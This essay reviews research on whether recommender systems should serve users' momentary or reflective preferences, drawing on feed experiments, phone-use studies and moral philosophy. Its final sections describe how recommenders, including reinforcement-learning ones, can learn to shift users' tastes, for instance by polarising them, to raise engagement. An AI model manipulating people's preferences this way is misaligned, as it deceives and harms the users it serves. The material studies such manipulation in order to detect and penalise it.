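Twitter's internal experiments had already found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed, so by that measure they clearly preferred it. But when asked, users preferred the engagement feed by about two percentage points, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed by about four.

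Readers saw anger in 62% of the engagement feed's political tweets, against 52% in the chronological feed, though the engagement feed didn't contain noticeably more politics. It also left them feeling worse about the other political side. Still, readers welcomed most of the tweets the ranking picked, including more than half of the political ones.

The result is harder to attribute to engagement ranking because Twitter may have separately boosted tweets by its owner, Elon Musk. His tweets appeared 1,387 times in the engagement feeds and 151 times in the chronological ones, and no other account gained nearly as much. The newsletter Platformer alleged at the time that Twitter had changed its code to boost Musk's tweets, which he denied.

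Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness and fewer partisan tweets than the engagement feed.

Ranking tweets by what readers said they wanted made the feed less partisan, almost entirely by leaving out the other side. Readers saw fewer tweets from their political opponents and fewer attacks on their own camp, but about as many attacks on their opponents as before. Agan and colleagues found the opposite for race and religion on Facebook, where people's stated wishes favoured their own group less than the ranking did. Favouring one's own political side may be more a considered preference than a reflex, in which case asking people what they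 want will not remove it.

The random tie-breaking may have mattered a good deal. The two feeds shared two or three tweets on average, so a participant rated about eighteen different tweets. Participants wanted about eleven of these, but the feed had room for only ten. When the researchers broke ties against tweets that were hostile to the other side, the feed contained much less hostility and didn't increase readers' exposure to their own side. A platform could also search thousands of posts for courteous ones from the other side, whereas this experiment used only twenty tweets, about half of which Twitter had picked for engagement.

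Twitter became X a few months after the audit and has since changed its weights, so the audit describes an earlier system. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users as a whole. Piccardi and colleagues later tested one practical implication by moving posts hostile to the other political side further down people's feeds on X, and Milli and colleagues report that users liked and shared as much as before. It is less clear whether a feed's effect on political feelings lasts. Guess and colleagues (2023) experimented with ranking on Facebook and Instagram for up to three months and found no significant effect on hostility between parties.

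### Videos that disappoint once opened

Suppose Ruth taps a video, expecting an easy song from the thumbnail, and finds after three minutes that it is mostly an advertisement for guitar strings. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of letdown in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*. They use "tolerance" to mean continuing with an item for a while before abandoning it as uninteresting.

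Two surveys run through a Chinese website for software developers drew 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses. About 59% of respondents felt frustrated or felt they had wasted their time when they spent a long while on a recommendation that turned out to be uninteresting. 70% said they would stop using the platform if this kept happening, though people threaten to leave platforms more often than they actually do. The questions were also somewhat leading, and developers may be unusually impatient with bad software.

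Zou and colleagues therefore also looked at behaviour in records from the shopping site Taobao and the video app Kuaishou. People who had more of these apparent letdowns in one week were more likely to be less active in the next. This correlation doesn't show that the letdowns caused the drop in activity, because someone who is already losing interest in an app will probably also abandon more videos.

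A live experiment on another Chinese video platform with tens of millions of users provides better evidence. The platform's ranking model had been trained to count every click as a success. The researchers changed the training data so that a click counted as a full success only if the person watched a larger share of the video than they usually did. Shorter viewings counted as failures in two tests and as weak successes in two others, where they counted for less the further they fell below the person's average. Each test gave 80,000 users the new version for seven days.

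| Shorter viewings treated as | Change in next-day return rate | Change in time on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, test 1 | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| Failures, test 2 | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| Weak successes, test 1 | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Weak successes, test 2 | +0.58% | −1.77% |

The daily changes in the return rate ranged from −1.8% to +2.7%, so none of the four averages is reliable by itself. But the rate rose on 21 of the 28 days, which makes a small overall gain plausible. In three of the tests people spent less time on the platform, so a company that judged the change by viewing time would have rejected it.

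This is a different problem from Ruth's late-night gossip. She opened the guitar-string advertisement because she had misjudged it, and it disappointed her momentary self as much as her long-term self. A better thumbnail would have solved the problem without considering what she would want on reflection. Watching less than usual is also a crude sign of disappointment, since Ruth might leave a good lesson after thirty seconds because it has already shown her the chord she needed.

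### From 22 minutes a day to 31% of use

People who foresee their own lapses may pay for a way to prevent them. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) used this idea to estimate how much phone use comes from weak self-control. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements that didn't mention phones or social media. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their screen time for about three months. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, so their measure of social media use includes ordinary browsing.

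For three weeks, a randomly chosen quarter of the participants could earn $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use of the six apps. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the participants without a bonus, a fall of 39%. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. The researchers took this as evidence of habit, reasoning that using the apps less for a while had made people want them less.

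A separate random draw gave 60% of participants a tool for limiting their time on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and most users couldn't override it immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. People wanted $4.20 on average to give up the tool for three weeks, though someone who trusted their own self-control would have no reason to value it.

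The estimate of 31% comes from combining these results in a model. It represents habit as a stock, s, which grows with use, x, and fades over time:

sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ)

A period lasts three weeks, and ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, is the share of the stock that carries over from one period to the next. A larger stock makes a person want to use the apps more. At the moment of use, temptation increases that desire beyond what the person would have chosen in advance. Allcott and colleagues assume that the limits remove this temptation completely, so they estimate its direct effect at 22 minutes a day. If the limits removed only part of it, the true effect would be larger.

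Removing temptation also weakens the habit, which lowers use again. A simplified calculation gives an idea of how much this adds. Suppose people ignore the effect of today's use on tomorrow's habits. This is close to what the researchers found, because participants who knew about the bonus three weeks ahead hardly began cutting back before it started. The sequence of 56, 19 and 12 minutes then implies that ρ is about 0.29 and that each extra minute in the habit stock adds about 1.16 minutes of use. With steady use of x minutes a day, the stock settles at 0.29x/(1 − 0.29), or about 0.41x, and accounts for 1.16 × 0.41x, or about 0.48x, of the use. Nearly half of any lasting reduction is therefore the result of weaker habit, and the total effect of removing temptation is:

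22/(1 − 0.48) ≈ 42 minutes a day

The researchers' fuller model, which allows for a little foresight, puts it at 48 minutes, or 31% of what people used at the start.

In the experiment, the limits reduced app use by a measured 22 minutes. The rest of the 48 minutes was not observed and depends on the model being right about how habits build up and fade. The 48-minute figure also doesn't show how much of the excess is due to recommendations. Ruth could overuse Instagram because of its ranking, her friends' messages or the phone being next to her bed.

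*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, stresses how much people differ. Self-control problems add less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants, but more than 100 for 13%. The brief acknowledges that the data come from the start of the pandemic and predate the spread of short videos. The researchers also guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and just making the tool available would probably have had a smaller effect.

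### Other explanations for the gap

All of these experiments rely to some extent on self-reports, and people may misreport what they want, for instance to look good. This is a serious worry for Khambatta and colleagues, because the word "ideally" strongly encourages a respectable answer, and few people like to tell a Stanford researcher that they want to read about a paternity scandal. The people who rated the finance tips higher risked nothing by doing so, and even the $2.19 a month was hypothetical.

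Participants' wish to look good is a less convincing explanation of the Twitter results. Those who wanted to appear fair-minded should have rejected attacks on their political opponents, but the feed built from their answers kept about as many of these attacks as the engagement feed did. However, they may not have thought it was embarrassing to approve of such attacks.

In the phone experiment, people's behaviour backed up their survey answers. They might have set limits to please the researchers, and Allcott and colleagues cite Carrera and colleagues (2021), who showed that people sometimes accept such restrictions for that reason or out of confusion. But Carrera and colleagues studied a single decision about an unfamiliar contract, and keeping up a pretence on one's own phone for twelve weeks takes more effort. The choices about money also had a small chance of being carried out. Finally,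 the limits and the bonus helped most among people who had said beforehand that they wanted to cut down, which should not have happened if those answers had been mere politeness.

Hindsight is another possible source of error. By the time Ruth regrets an evening of clips, the fun is over and she is just tired, so she may undervalue what she got from them. If hindsight produced the gap, the gap should appear only after the event. Khambatta and colleagues asked people both before and after they read the article whether it would leave them better off. The ideal article led by 0.69 points beforehand and by 0.71 afterwards. People also set the phone limits in advance, for the following day. Hindsight could explain much more of the frustration that Zou and colleagues' respondents reported, since the researchers asked them to recall occasions that had already ended badly.

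But judgements made in advance can be distorted too. Someone setting tomorrow's limit at breakfast doesn't feel how lonely or tired they will be at eleven at night, and may underestimate how much they will need the distraction, so the earlier judgement isn't automatically more accurate. The phone experiment does provide a check over time, because participants lived with their limits for weeks and could raise them for the next day or opt out altogether. They mostly kept them, and only about 4% opted out permanently.

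The hardest possibility to dismiss is that people really enjoy the material they say they don't want, but discount that enjoyment when asked for a considered judgement. Readers in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment said they enjoyed the actual-preference articles more. Many people learn to think of personal finance as a good use of time and celebrity scandal as a waste of it, regardless of what they get out of either. Their answers to a question about "time well spent" may reflect that lesson. The experiment can establish that people enjoy different articles from the ones they approve of, but it can't establish whether a recommender should follow enjoyment or approval.

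In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, the bonus group cut its phone use by 39% and scored slightly higher on an overall index of well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations. The improvement came from better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly, which suggests that the excess use had not been a source of great enjoyment. People apparently lost little by cutting back, though they didn't gain much either.

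Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year for all American social media users. Estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. By these estimates, a person can spend an hour a day more on a platform than they would like and still be much better off than without it.

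## Whether reflective preferences deserve more weight than momentary ones

A designer cannot determine by experiment whether to recommend the article that readers enjoy or the one they approve of, because the choice depends on whether approval deserves more weight than enjoyment.

Ruth faces the same conflict at 11 pm, when she wants to watch the next clip but wishes she didn't. A designer could side with her impulse, side with her judgement, favour neither, or set aside her preferences and consider what is good for her.

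### Respect for choice and the value of an idle hour

The simplest policy is to give Ruth the clips. She is an adult, she is harming nobody, and she knows better than the company what kind of day she has had. If the company hid the clips because it thought guitar practice would be better for her, it would be overriding her choice for her own good, which is paternalism.

Ruth's pleasure in gossip is also real. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives the example of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent may be right, but the child isn't making a mistake, because the chocolate really is pleasant. Someone who pays more than necessary for electricity has made a mistake by their own standards, since the cheaper supplier sells exactly the same thing. Ruth's gossip is more like the chocolate. If the company calls her choice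 a mistake, it can claim to be helping her get what she wants when it has actually decided that her pleasure doesn't count for enough.

Sunstein and Thaler, the best-known advocates of "nudging" people towards better choices, reply that nobody can simply defer to people's choices. As Infante and colleagues recount, they imagine a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is displayed most prominently. The director can't give customers what they would have chosen anyway, because what they choose depends on the display. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that a well-meaning director should arrange the food for the customers' benefit. Ruth's app has the same problem, since it has to show some video first.

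But some ways of influencing people are more respectful than others. Hausman and Welch, whose work Infante and colleagues discuss, distinguish rational persuasion from "shaping", which uses flaws in people's decision-making to steer them. A message telling Ruth that it is midnight gives her a reason to stop. Burying the gossip several screens down works only because she is too tired to look for it. Autoplay is also shaping, although it isn't paternalistic, because the company doesn't use it for her good. A company therefore can't defend an engagement feed just by calling the alternative paternalistic.

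Respect for choice doesn't by itself favour the momentary choice either. Suppose Ruth tells the app on Saturday morning to stop showing her gossip after eleven. If she wants gossip that night, the company must override either that wish or her decision from the morning. Favouring the later choice requires a further reason, which will exist on some nights, such as when she has had a terrible day and needs cheering up.

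Idle pleasure can matter to the long-term self as well as to the momentary user. Ruth may think, on reflection, that half an hour of gossip is a good end to a working day, and a system that served her long-term self would then show it to her. She probably wouldn't want a lesson on chord shapes at that hour, either in the moment or on reflection. Her momentary and reflective preferences conflict over the clips she is still watching at midnight.

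### The desires a person stands behind

Frankfurt's theory gives a reason to side with Ruth's judgement. His central example is an unwilling addict, who takes a drug while wishing not to want it. Frankfurt thinks that by siding with one of his two conflicting desires, the addict makes it more truly his own. When the other desire wins, he is, in a phrase that Brown quotes, a "passive bystander to the forces that move him". If Ruth feels the same way about the clips, a company that follows her clicks is serving a force that acts on her.

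Frankfurt calls someone who doesn't care which of their desires they act on a "wanton". A feed that followed a wanton's impulses would not frustrate any second-order desire, so his theory supports overriding clicks only for people who have a view about what they click on.

Brown argues that behaviour can't reveal such views. Suppose Ruth skips one video and stays on the next for twelve seconds. Brown lists six possible explanations:

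- She enjoys videos like the second one and would like more.
- It caught her eye, but she has no considered preference between the two kinds.
- It caught her eye, but she thinks such videos are a waste of time and would rather see more like the first.
- She thinks both are a waste of time and wants something else.
- She wasn't watching, because someone was talking to her.
- She watched because she hated it, and wants no more.

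The platform records twelve seconds in every case. Brown concludes that recommenders that rely on such signals frustrate second-order desires by design, and that a better system would have to ask people what they want.

The list shows that one observation is ambiguous, but a long record may be less so. If Ruth searches for guitar lessons every Saturday, saves them, and has twice deleted the app late on a Sunday night, her behaviour is considerable evidence of what she would like to want. Milli and colleagues' participants also wanted most of the tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking chose for them. Brown's claim that behaviour is a poor indicator of second-order desires is therefore better supported than Brown's claim that nobody can infer them from it.

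Brown also thinks behavioural feeds can help people discover what they want. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". A recommender that gave House only what she asked for might never have shown her these. Brown suggests platforms could keep this benefit while giving users more control, for instance by telling them that they often engage with material popular in a certain group and asking whether they would like more.

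The same process can mislead people. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim in Whitechapel, London, whose feed is full of posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She decides that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts seeing less of her relatives, but the system was mainly using her neighbourhood. Brown therefore wants recommenders to include an explanation of what "users like you" means. The philosopher Casey Doyle worries, more basically, that people who defer to an algorithm about their own minds give up responsibility for making up their minds. Brown replies that House didn't defer, because she answered for herself the question that the recommendations raised.

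A well-known objection to Frankfurt's theory is that a second-order desire is still a desire, so it is unclear why it should outrank the others. If it needs the backing of a third-order desire, that one will need backing too, and so on without end. Frankfurt answers that people settle the matter by deciding which desire to identify with, and that they partly make themselves who they are by doing so. This works for someone who has decided, but it helps less with Ruth if she vows on Monday to practise, laughs at the idea on Wednesday and has never really made up her mind.

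### What a better-informed Ruth would want

Another way to favour reflection is to ask what Ruth would prefer if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned well. Informed-preference accounts hold that a person's good consists in satisfying such preferences. Taken literally, this gives odd results, because a fully informed Ruth would already know every chord and have no use for a beginners' lesson. Ideal-adviser accounts avoid the problem by asking what the informed Ruth would want for the actual Ruth.

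Many behavioural economists rely on a similar idea. Sunstein and Thaler define bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The economist's task is then to work out what people would have chosen under those conditions. Infante and colleagues call this "preference purification", a term they take from Hausman.

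Infante and colleagues object that behavioral welfare economics treats each person as an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. The shell causes the mistakes, and the agent has consistent preferences that could be uncovered. But nobody has explained how the agent arrives at those preferences. System 2, or deliberate reasoning, cannot simply fill the agent's role. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes it as a process that system 1, or automatic thinking, activates when it runs into difficulty, and Infante and colleagues see no reason to expect such a supporting process to have a complete set of preferences of its own.

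"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" uses a thought experiment to test whether removing a person's reasoning errors would reveal a fixed preference. Joe goes to the cafeteria and takes cream cake or fruit, whichever is at the front. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there may be no correct way to weigh one against the other. If his reasoning doesn't settle the matter, he can take whatever is at the front, as Joe does, without breaking any rule of logic. Removing all of Joe's errors may therefore fail to uncover a fixed preference.

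Suppose Ruth knows exactly how much another twenty minutes of gossip would amuse her and how much duller she would feel tomorrow. Even with perfect self-control, she would still have to decide whether the amusement was worth feeling duller.

In practice, people also reflect in a particular mood. Infante and colleagues cite an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in which workers chose free snacks to receive a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks than those who chose after lunch, even when the snacks would arrive at the same time of day. The workers' current hunger affected their choices even a week ahead. Ruth's plans for next week may likewise depend on whether someone asks her after a good night's sleep or a bad one.

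*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together. An economist could ask which preferences would fit with Ruth's other attitudes without supposing that an inner Ruth already holds them. This answers the complaint about implausible psychology, but it doesn't resolve SuperReasoner's difficulty with the cake, where several sets of preferences would fit equally well.

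The critique matters more for recommendation when a person's judgements vary more. Ruth's preference between cake and fruit depends on how they are displayed, but that hardly matters if she would choose sleep over a second hour of clips in every mood except while watching them. If her choice between sleep and clips also changes with the day of the week and the wording of the question, a company that claims to serve her "true" preference is probably inventing it.

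### Two selves and no referee

The economist Thomas Schelling doubted that one side of a divided person is the real one. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), he distinguishes this kind of division from an ordinary change of mood. A traveller who expects to want a film tonight, and makes sure that his hotel room has a television, is acting as a manager who looks after all of his own wants, present and future. Another traveller asks for a room without a television because he expects to want the film. He has no such manager, only selves that take turns in command and disagree about what should happen during each other's turns.

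Schelling's main example comes from a film of *Moby Dick*. After the whale has taken Captain Ahab's leg, the blacksmith must seal the wound with a hot iron, and Ahab begs him not to. The sailors hold Ahab down anyway, and he later shows no sign of resenting it. Schelling at first thought this an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked them afterwards. Then he began to doubt what his gratitude would prove, since it would come from a self no longer in pain and he was imagining it while in no danger of being burned. He noticed a similar bias in his views about getting out of bed, because he wrote only when awake and the self that preferred to stay in bed had no say.

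Nearly all surveys about feeds have the same bias, because people seldom fill them in while absorbed in a video at midnight.

Schelling concludes that "both selves can be authentic." The question then is how to divide things fairly between them, as it would be between two people. He doubts that anyone can measure whether one self's gain outweighs the other's loss, for the same reason that many economists doubt anyone can compare gains and losses between two people. In practice, people side with one self or the other. For Ruth, a fair division might be half an hour of gossip followed by a screen that makes it easy to stop.

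Schelling reports Jon Elster's suggestion that the authentic self is the one that plans ahead. Usually only one self does this, and it tries to restrain the other, which cares only about the current episode. Planning does make Ruth's daytime side a better representative of her overall interests, since it can take account of her evenings, while her late-night side ignores her mornings. But a self can plan well and still be dangerous. Schelling mentions girls with anorexia, who have learned to control their food intake so thoroughly that they can no longer relax that control. Most people would side with their appetite against their restraint.

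### Comparing choices without naming a true self

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid taking sides. They define welfare by choices alone, without asking which inner preferences the choices express. The usual rule in economics is that x is better than y for a person who chooses x over y. This rule fails when the choice depends on things like the order of a menu or the time of day. Bernheim and Rangel call such circumstances "ancillary conditions" and replace the rule with a stricter one:

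x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

Here "never" covers every condition the analyst counts as relevant. Suppose Ruth chooses twice what she will do at 11.30 tonight, first in the morning and again at 11.30. In both cases she is choosing for the same tired woman in the same bed, and the only difference is when she chooses. Suppose also that her choice between two options stays the same when others are available.

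| Options | Choice in the morning | Choice at 11.30 pm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip clip or disguised advertisement | Gossip clip | Gossip clip | Gossip clip is better |
| Short song tutorial or padded version of it | Short tutorial | Short tutorial | Short tutorial is better |
| Guitar lesson or gossip clip | Guitar lesson | Gossip clip | No answer |
| Sleep or gossip clip | Sleep | Gossip clip | No answer |

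Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule can't rank options in a circle, with a better than b, b better than c, and c better than a. Also, if a person would choose an option from a given set under some relevant condition, the rule never ranks anything else in that set as better. Among all rules with this second property, theirs ranks the most pairs of options. In some simple settings, it gives the same results as treating each condition as a separate self and approving a change only if every self gains, but it doesn't assume that such selves exist.

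The rule counts against the disguised advertisement and the padded tutorial, which is useful because companies can profit from both, but it doesn't settle the disputed case of sleep and gossip. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a person who reverses an earlier choice when the moment comes. Some people would trust the earlier choice because self-control is less likely to lapse at a distance. Others would trust the later one because people fully appreciate a pleasure only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy" and recommend accepting the ambiguity.

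The word "never" also makes the rule strict. If Ruth picks the padded tutorial on one evening in a thousand, the rule no longer ranks the two tutorials. A feed shows people so many sets of options, in so many moods, that the rule may be able to rank few of those options against each other.

An analyst can rank more options by excluding some choices, such as those made when the person was confused or manipulated. If the analyst excludes everything Ruth chooses after 11 pm, sleep ranks above gossip. But this requires a reason from outside the choice data, and saying that her late-night self isn't really her would just return to the dispute over which self counts. In some cases there is a better reason, which is that excluding a choice overrules no decision if she never made one. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a gripping video leads Ruth to the next one before she has considered whether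 to stop. This reasoning would exclude many autoplayed clips, but not a clip that Ruth searched for by name.

### Measures other than preference

Khosrowi and Beck object both to inferring preferences from behaviour and to inferring welfare from preferences. They argue that recommender research has no coherent account of either inference and relies on old economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. They also doubt that recommenders have real information about the preferences that matter for welfare.

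An engineer can make many recommendations without a theory of welfare, just as a librarian can recommend good books without one. A clear guitar lesson is plainly better than a muddled one. But when Ruth's choices, ratings and plans conflict, the engineer has to decide which to follow. Khosrowi and Beck call for research to provide the missing theory, and their argument leaves open whether some kind of preference is the right measure of welfare. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues that economists may rely on informed preferences, though it accepts that this approach faces serious difficulties.

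Hedonists measure what is good for Ruth by how she feels. They would count her enjoyment of the clips in full, along with her tiredness the next day, and would not treat either her impulse or her judgement as decisive. If the clips didn't cut into her sleep and their only harm was to make her feel guilty, a hedonist might advise her to keep watching and stop feeling guilty.

Feelings are hard to measure, however. Infante and colleagues note that people's judgements of their own happiness depend on what they happen to be thinking about, so asking about happiness brings back the problem of context. Bernheim sees serious conceptual difficulties in measuring well-being directly. Ruth may also want to play the guitar even if practising brings her more frustration than joy. A hedonist can reply that such projects usually bring satisfaction later. When they don't, the hedonist has to say that Ruth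 would lose nothing by giving up, which many people will find hard to believe.

Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as health, knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. On this view, Ruth could be perfectly content with clips and still be missing something. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray et al., 2022) takes a step in this direction by collecting values that seem relevant to recommenders. The obvious objection is that a company would be imposing its list on users who never agreed to it, though companies already do this on a small scale when they lower the scores of clickbait or poor-quality news. The paper also argues that designers can't avoid such judgements by letting people vote, because someone has to decide what the vote is about. A short list of things almost everyone accepts as good,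 such as sleep, is easier to defend than a rule that ranks guitar lessons above gossip.

Sgarro and Ramachandran prefer Amartya Sen's idea of capabilities, which are people's real freedoms to live in ways they have reason to value. By this standard, the app does well if Ruth can easily find a lesson or stop watching, whatever she then does. This is less paternalistic than a list of worthy activities, but it doesn't determine which video should come first. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest judging a system by standards that suit its role and are negotiated by the people it affects. A music-learning app, unlike a comedy app, could then properly nag Ruth about her practice. A general video app has no settled role, so people would first have to agree on what it is for.

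### Reflection as evidence and reflection as authority

There are two reasons behind the advice to trust Ruth's considered judgement. The first is that reflection is good evidence of what is good for her. When she thinks about her evenings, she can consider how she felt on the last ten mornings, which she tends to ignore at midnight. A hedonist or an objective-list theorist can accept this, and so can Hausman, who holds that preferences are usually a guide to well-being but don't constitute it. Like any evidence, her judgement can be wrong, and better evidence can outweigh it.

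The other claim is that her considered judgement has authority because it is her life, even if she is wrong about what would make her happy. Suppose careful records show that Ruth sleeps just as well after an hour of clips and is more cheerful the next day. She reads them and still tells the app to stop, because she thinks watching clips is a poor way to spend her life. If her judgement mattered only as evidence of what makes her happy, the company would have a reason to keep showing her clips. Continuing to show them would be a strange way to treat an adult who knows the facts and has given a clear instruction.

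The case for giving Ruth's preference authority is strong here because she made the decision herself. It rests on the same respect for choice that supports serving the momentary user. It doesn't extend to a preference that a company attributes to her, such as a model's estimate of what she would "ideally" like to read. She never gave that instruction, so the estimate can count only as evidence, alongside her clicks, her ratings and how she feels the next day.

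The difference matters most when reflection is little more than guilt or social pressure. The lawyer in Brown's example chose law to please her parents and now wants to be a painter. Ten years earlier, she might still have endorsed her parents' plan and scolded herself for every hour she spent painting. If only endorsement mattered, her desire to paint would have counted as an unwelcome impulse, and a feed that served her reflective self would have hidden the art videos. Brown's account can avoid this result because it also requires self-understanding. The younger lawyer did not yet see that she was following her parents' wishes, or know what kind of life would suit her.

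Guilt is weak evidence when it reflects what other people think of gossip rather than how gossip affects Ruth. Her judgement deserves more weight if it concerns something specific, like falling asleep at work, and she still holds it after noticing where it came from. Its origin alone doesn't discredit it, since she probably learned from her parents that sleep matters, and they were right.

People may also give explicit instructions under pressure. Schelling worried that if people could bind themselves by law, others would force them to do it "voluntarily". He cites a Los Angeles judge who offered a woman convicted of welfare fraud probation instead of six months in jail if she agreed to sterilisation. Milder versions of this problem could arise with recommenders. A teenager whose family disapproves of homosexuality might tell an app to hide everything on the subject, out of shame or because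 a parent is watching. What the teenager lingers on could then be better evidence of what they would endorse if they were free to, but a company that acted on that evidence could expose them to the people they fear.

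## How recommendations change the tastes they are meant to serve

A company that follows Ruth's considered judgement must consider that its own app may have helped to form it. Suppose the app shows her celebrity gossip all winter. She gets to know the people involved, so each new clip means more to her than it would have in autumn, and she gets into the habit of opening the app in bed. By spring she finishes more of the gossip clips. The company adds this behaviour to its training data, and the retrained model correctly predicts that she will finish even more of them. That prediction is accurate partly because the app's earlier recommendations helped to change what she watches.

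Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe two ways in which a recommender can change its own data. It can change what its users like, or change who uses it by driving away people who dislike the feed. If a news site promotes inflammatory articles, its predictions may improve simply because its moderate readers have left. Such changes aren't always bad. A collision alarm, for example, also changes its own data by making drivers brake, which is its purpose.

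### The next click and the long run

The ranking scores described so far are based on predictions about one item at a time, so a system that follows them shows whatever Ruth is most likely to respond to now. Other systems use reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and learns which sequences bring the most total reward. In a recommender, the actions are recommendations, the reward is usually engagement, and the total may cover many sessions.

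Suppose the app shows Ruth one video a night. In this made-up example, she has a 0.6 probability of finishing a comedy clip and a 0.4 probability of finishing a true-crime clip. Each true-crime clip increases her interest in the genre and raises the probability that she finishes the next one by 0.1, up to 0.9, while the probability for comedy stays at 0.6.

| Nights so far | Videos finished if the app always shows comedy | Videos finished if it always shows true crime |
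|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| 30 | 18.0 | 25.5 |

A short-sighted system shows comedy every night and never learns that true crime would lead to more finished videos over the month. A system that optimises for the whole month gets fewer finished videos at first, catches up on the fifth night and ends with over 40% more. It only has to learn that one sequence of recommendations leads to more finished videos than another, which doesn't require any concept of taste.

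Ruth's new taste is worth more to the platform because it is stronger than her old one. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give other reasons why some tastes are worth more than others. The platform may have more material that suits those tastes, or the people who hold them may choose more predictably.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The platform has identical records of them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics next. A realistic model of recommendation therefore has to include interests that the platform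 can't observe. In such a model, a recommendation can raise later engagement either by suiting those interests or by changing them.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call the strategy of changing users' interests "user tampering". Their test compares what a system recommends with what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on anyone's interests. If the two ever differ, the system is exploiting its influence. The system that shows Ruth true crime fails this test, because without the influence her probability would stay at 0.4 and the system would show her comedy.

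To see whether an ordinary algorithm would learn to tamper, they simulated a news feed that made 30 recommendations to each user from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Drawing on studies of social media, they programmed the users to become keener on their own side after seeing an article from the other. The algorithm spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side a user was on. In the second quarter it mostly recommended the opposing side, which got few clicks but hardened the user's views. It then recommended the user's own side, which the user was now more likely to click on. It did this to left-wing and right-wing users but not to centrists.

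Kasirzadeh and Evans built the opportunity to influence people into their simulation, so the result can't show that real feeds offer it. It does show that a standard algorithm can find and use such an opportunity without being told to.

### Shifts that nobody planned

A short-sighted system can change Ruth's tastes even though it can't plan to. Suppose she finishes gossip clips with a probability of 0.50 and guitar videos with a probability of 0.48, and each video she sees raises the probability for its own kind by 0.02. The system shows her a gossip clip on the first night because gossip is slightly ahead, and this puts gossip further ahead on the second. After ten nights, gossip is at 0.70 and guitar is still at 0.48. If guitar had started 0.02 ahead, Ruth would have become keener on guitar videos instead.

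This is why *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), an early version of Carroll and colleagues' work, argues against relying on short-sightedness as a safeguard.

Short-sightedness is also hard to guarantee. Krueger and colleagues designed a simple game in which a learner could give up half a point now to gain a full point in the next round. They rewarded it only for the current round, so ordinary learners didn't make the sacrifice. The researchers then trained many copies at once, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and many of the learners began to make the sacrifice. Copies that happened to make it scored higher when the researchers compared them, so the selection favoured them, even though each copy was still learning only from immediate rewards.

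In a toy news recommender, the same procedure improved predictions and made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only with learners whose accuracy exceeded 60%, which suggests that weaker learners couldn't take advantage of the drift. Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner to a different environment at every step so that it would not benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple game but not in the news recommender.

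A company could create a similar selection process by accident. It might train every version of its ranking model on the next click, test each version on a separate group of users for three months, and keep the one whose users are most active at the end. If one version had made its users easier to please, the company would tend to keep it without knowing why its users were more active.

### Estimating a shift and penalising it

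Carroll and colleagues propose that companies estimate such changes before they release a recommender. The first step is to learn how preferences move. A platform's records contain what it showed people and what they chose, but not what they preferred. The researchers therefore assume a rule that connects the two:

Probability of choosing an item ∝ exp(b × value of the item to the user)

The larger b is, the more reliably people choose what they value most. A neural network takes a user's history as input and estimates which preferences would best explain the next choice. After training on many histories, it implicitly models how preferences change in response to different recommendations.

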